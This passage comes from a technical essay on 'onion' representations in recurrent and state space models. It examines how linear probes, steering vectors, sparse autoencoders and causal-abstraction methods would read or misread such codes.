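But these results concern the length of the vector, and an onion code depends on the relative sizes of the vector's parts. Normalisation divides all the parts by the same factor. The memory 1.16**a** + 0.4**b** has a length of about 1.23, so normalising it gives 0.95**a** + 0.33**b**, and the weight on **a** is still 2.9 times the weight on **b**. The sequences (a, b) and (b, a) give 1**a** + 0.4**b** and 0.4**a** + 1**b**, which have the same length and differ only in direction. A probe given only the length could not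 recover their order, even though the code stores order by magnitude. Normalisation therefore does not prevent an onion code, although the smallest layers could still be hard to distinguish from the many other features in a residual stream.

A better reason to doubt that Transformers use onion representations is that they rarely need to pack a sequence into one vector. A Transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and can look back at any of them through attention. A GRU uses feedback from each output to peel a layer off its hidden state, but a Transformer starts a new residual stream for each token and can't change an earlier vector this way. It would have to copy the onion forward and subtract everything it had already produced, when it could usually just look up the original token.

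State space models have no such store, so they are more likely to use an onion code. *Mamba* is the best-known example. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) writes the state of Mamba's second version as a sum over all past tokens, each multiplied by a product of decay factors between 0 and 1. If every token enters at a similar strength, the latest one has the largest weight. This order is the reverse of the GRUs' and suits backwards recall. To give the first token the largest weight, the model would have to write later tokens more weakly, as the GRUs do by closing their gates.

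A single Mamba block can't easily close its gate gradually. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), it computes its gate from the current input alone, whereas a GRU also uses its old state. If the inputs carry no information about position, a repeated token enters the state the same way each time, and the copies differ only in how much each has decayed. Real models stack many blocks and mix neighbouring tokens before the gate, so later blocks can receive information about position. They could use it to close their gates gradually or to give each position its own subspace.

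## Which kind of linearity fails, and what follows for interpretability methods

An onion code is a sum of vectors, so it is linear in one sense. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the LRH into two claims, and the onion code satisfies only the first. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, each weighted by that feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear function of the activations can recover each feature's value to within a small error.

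Garg and colleagues prove that the second is more demanding than the first, though people often treat the two as equivalent. Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once. With a nonlinear decoder, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. A linear decoder needs roughly k² dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions required.

The hand-built onion code satisfies linear representation exactly if each pairing of token and position is treated as a feature with value 1 or 0. Each feature has a fixed vector, such as 0.4**a** for "a in position 2" and 0.16**a** for "a in position 3". The memory for (a, b, a) is the sum of the vectors for the three pairings present. Csordás and colleagues don't distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, but their equations imply that the code satisfies the first and fails the second.

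### Why a linear function can't read the second token

Consider only sequences of three tokens, each of them a or b. The weights always add up to 1.56, so the coefficient of **a** determines the whole state:

| Sequence | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of **a** | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.56 |
| Is the second token a? | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

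All eight states lie on one straight line in activation space. Along a line, a linear function can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a linear probe is a single threshold on the coefficient of **a**. But the correct answer changes three times along the line, so even the best threshold gets only six of the eight sequences right. If the probe has to output 1 for yes and 0 for no, its worst error is at least 0.5, which is no better than always outputting 0.5.

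This proof doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on the angle between **a** and **b**. Extra dimensions don't help as long as every channel shrinks at the same rate, whereas in the problem that Garg and colleagues study, enough of them make every feature linearly accessible. A trained GRU can shrink its channels at different rates, and then the vectors for a token at different positions are no longer exactly parallel. A linear probe could in principle use those differences, but on the 64-channel networks it recovered only 1% of sequences.

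The first token is an exception, because it is "a" exactly when the coefficient is at least 1, which a linear output layer can check. Later tokens quickly get harder to read, because the answer for position j changes 2^j − 1 times along the line, which is 511 times for the ninth token. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units would need at least 510 units to read the ninth token, since each unit can add at most one bend along the line, whereas peeling reaches that token by repeating one simple step. The number of units required may partly explain why the MLP probe did so badly.

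### Other ways to define linearity

Chris Olah proposed a different test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A representation is linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity. The test allows features with several dimensions, which Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt to easily. But if representations weren't linear in this sense, basic questions such as how to think about weights would be open again.

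The onion code passes the addition test and fails the scaling test. Stretching 0.16**a** to 0.4**a** moves the token from third position to second instead of making it more intense. In Olah's account every ray from the origin has a fixed meaning, but in an onion a single ray stands for a token in any of nine positions. This conflict remains even if one argues that a token is either in a position or not, and so has no intensity to scale. The onion code also clearly fails a third test, that a linear function can nearly recover a feature's intensity, which Olah considered but wasn't confident belonged in the definition.

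Momeni and colleagues regard the onion and the spiral as compressed tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way to bind a filler, such as a token, to a role, such as a position. To build one, you multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector to get a grid of numbers, then add up the grids for all the pairs. If no role vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear function can extract the filler for any role. Momeni and colleagues cite *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) as evidence that networks learn such codes without being explicitly trained to. They point out that the onion edit multiplies a token vector by a scale vector channel by channel, which keeps only the diagonal of the grid, with the scales serving as role vectors.

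This suggests that the codes in small and large GRUs differ mainly in their role vectors. A linear function can separate the role vectors in a network with a compartment for each position, where they are large in different channels, but not in the hand-built onion, where they are all multiples of one another. Many codes could fall between these extremes.

Lee and colleagues propose stating the LRH for one model, one location in the model, one feature and one dataset, with an explicit tolerance for error, instead of asking whether it is true in general. They also separate the claim that a feature is linearly decodable from the claim that the model uses it. In one of their examples, a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy for black and white pieces but 99% for "my" and "your" pieces.

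The onion code shows why such details are needed. When the input ends, the first token is linearly accessible in the hand-built model's memory, but the third isn't. After two output steps, the third token is the outermost layer and becomes linearly accessible. However, being free to choose any feature makes it easy to rescue the hypothesis. The total coefficient of **a** is linearly accessible if the token vectors are linearly independent, so one could call that coefficient the feature and declare the code linear. Explaining the network's output would still require a nonlinear step to work out that a coefficient of 1.16 means "a in positions 1 and 3".

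### What linear methods would report

The hand-built code also shows how common interpretability tools could fail on an onion representation. A linear probe for the third token would do little better than chance, and a researcher might conclude that the network no longer stored the token. But a probe can fail either because the information is missing or because it is stored in another format.

A subspace swap would change too much. If the base is (a, b, a), stored as 1.16**a** + 0.4**b**, and the source is (b, a, b), stored as 0.4**a** + 1.16**b**, then copying the component along **a** from source to base gives 0.4**a** + 0.4**b**, which no input sequence produces.

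Steering vectors have a stranger effect. These are fixed vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some property, usually with an adjustable strength. Suppose that we add **a** at increasing strength to the memory for (b, b, b), which is 1.56**b**, and let the model decode:

| Strength | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
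| Output | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |

As the strength increases, the output runs through all eight sequences in order, like a binary counter. Along the way, a disappears from the third position and reappears in the second, so more strength does not simply mean "more a". Changing only the second token requires adding 0.4(**a** − **b**), as the onion edit does.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A standard SAE computes the strength of each direction with one linear step, then applies a simple function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and such a function to a linear probe doesn't greatly increase the number of features it can handle. Vompa (2026) concludes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that standard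 SAEs are effectively linear decoders.

If an onion representation has perpendicular token vectors, an SAE could learn one direction per token and reconstruct every state perfectly. For (a, b, a), the strengths would be 1.16 for a and 0.4 for b. Someone would naturally read this as "a lot of a and some b", which misses the order, and the perfect reconstruction would not reveal the omission. Someone who suspected an onion could sort the tokens by strength, but that recovers the whole sequence only if no token repeats, which is true of only about a quarter of random nine-token sequences in the repeat task.

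### An autoencoder that subtracts as it goes

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents an SAE whose encoder resembles peeling, and cites the onion result as one reason to look beyond linear accessibility. The encoder uses matching pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activations, subtracts the component along that direction, and repeats this on what remains. Each step is a linear projection, but the remainder depends on the earlier choices, so the later features are nonlinear functions of the original activations.

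Matching pursuit differs from onion peeling in how much it subtracts at each step. On 1.16**a** + 0.4**b**, it removes 1.16**a**, then 0.4**b**, leaving nothing, so it misses the second copy of a, as a standard SAE does. The onion decoder removes only 1**a** and leaves 0.16**a** for a later step. To recover repeated tokens, a matching-pursuit SAE would have to subtract a learned amount for each position, as the onion probe does.

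Matching pursuit should still help when token vectors overlap. If the first token has scale 1 and its direction overlaps by 0.1 with that of an absent token, a one-step encoder gives the absent token a reading of 0.1, which is more than the 0.064 that a real fourth token contributes. Subtracting the first token before measuring the others removes this false reading.

Costa and colleagues tested their matching pursuit SAE on hierarchical features rather than onion codes. Their artificial dataset had 20 concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. Two standard SAEs merged child concepts into their parents, and a third, designed for hierarchies, distorted the relations between siblings. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child structure and the sibling relations unless concepts on the same level overlapped heavily. On four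 pretrained vision models, it also reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. On paired images and captions, it found more features that responded to both, while standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for each.

Costa and colleagues regard the better reconstruction as only indirect evidence of features that linear encoders can't reach. They don't claim that their design is a better SAE in general, since it assumes that one can explain activations step by step, and a greedy early choice can be wrong.

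Vompa compared encoders on the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing one layer's activations with a standard SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit's reconstruction raised it by 0.041, but took 32 steps instead of one. Vompa attributes the smaller increase to the steep fall-off in the strengths of active features in language models. Matching pursuit works well when each strength is at most a fixed fraction of the one before. An onion without repeated tokens meets this condition, with a fraction of 0.4, but so does any code with a few very strong features. The result is therefore hardly evidence of onions in language models.

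### The cost of allowing nonlinear maps

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the main objection to searching with more flexible methods when linear ones might miss something. Interchange interventions belong to a framework called causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that editing either one has matching effects. DAS searches only for linear maps, but the framework also allows nonlinear ones.

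Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm can be aligned with every network under five assumptions, so a successful alignment is not evidence of how the network works. The set of possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

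Unlike the theorem, their experiments also cover networks that can't do the task. In one test, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi then gave it to someone, and it has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interventions succeeded 100% of the time on untrained, randomly initialised language models. With linear maps, they came close to 100% only on the trained model.

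This doesn't prove that linear maps are correct, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps track what the model has learned. They also found that their nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so generalisation may help to tell real structure from overfitting. They advise deciding case by case, and weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity where there is no reason to expect linear features.

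The onion edit does fairly well by that standard. It is a fixed formula with 2,176 learned numbers at size 64, not a general-purpose network. DAS, the linear search that failed on the same networks, had more freedom, with 2,016 free numbers in its 64-dimensional rotation and another 640 learned scores for assigning coordinates to positions. So extra flexibility can't explain why the onion edit succeeded where DAS failed. The edit also did much worse on control networks of the same size, which an unrestricted map would presumably have fitted too.

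The full onion map is more flexible than the edit. To show that their analysis fits the framework, Csordás and colleagues define an encoder that turns a hidden state h into a list of token vectors and a remainder:

F(h) = (x₁, …, x_L, r), where r = h − (s₁ ⊙ x₁ + … + s_L ⊙ x_L)

Here x_j is the learned vector for the token that the onion probe finds at position j, and s_j is the scale for that position. The inverse multiplies each vector by its scale and adds everything up again:

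F⁻¹(x₁, …, x_L, r) = r + s₁ ⊙ x₁ + … + s_L ⊙ x_L

One can replace x₃ in the list and convert back, which changes the third token and leaves the rest alone. By these formulas, an unedited state always comes back exactly, because the remainder absorbs the probe's errors. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence for this map, since even a probe that guessed at random would achieve it. The errors matter only when someone edits the list, because the edit then removes a token vector that wasn't there. Csordás and colleagues instead say that the probe's errors make the inverse approximate, and they compare the loss to an SAE's reconstruction error. (Their printed encoder starts its sum at the second token, apparently a misprint.)

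The probe inside the encoder contains a two-layer neural network, so the claim of a fixed form with few parameters holds for the inverse and the edit but less well for the encoder. The main intervention results don't depend on the probe, because the experimenters specified which token to remove.

This answers much of the objection by Sutter and colleagues, but not all of it. Csordás and colleagues replaced the assumption of linearity with another specific one, and the gates gave them a reason for it that didn't depend on the edit's success. However, they chose the formula after two linear hypotheses had failed, and researchers who keep trying formulas will eventually find one that fits. Other formulas can also fit, since the spiral edit fitted the word-repeating network better than the onion edit did. A useful further test would be to train the edit without some pairings of token and position,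 such as every sequence with the token "a" in position 5, and then try it on those sequences. If the network uses an onion code, the edit should still work, because the vector for "a" and the scale for position 5 can each be learned from other sequences. Csordás and colleagues don't report such a test.
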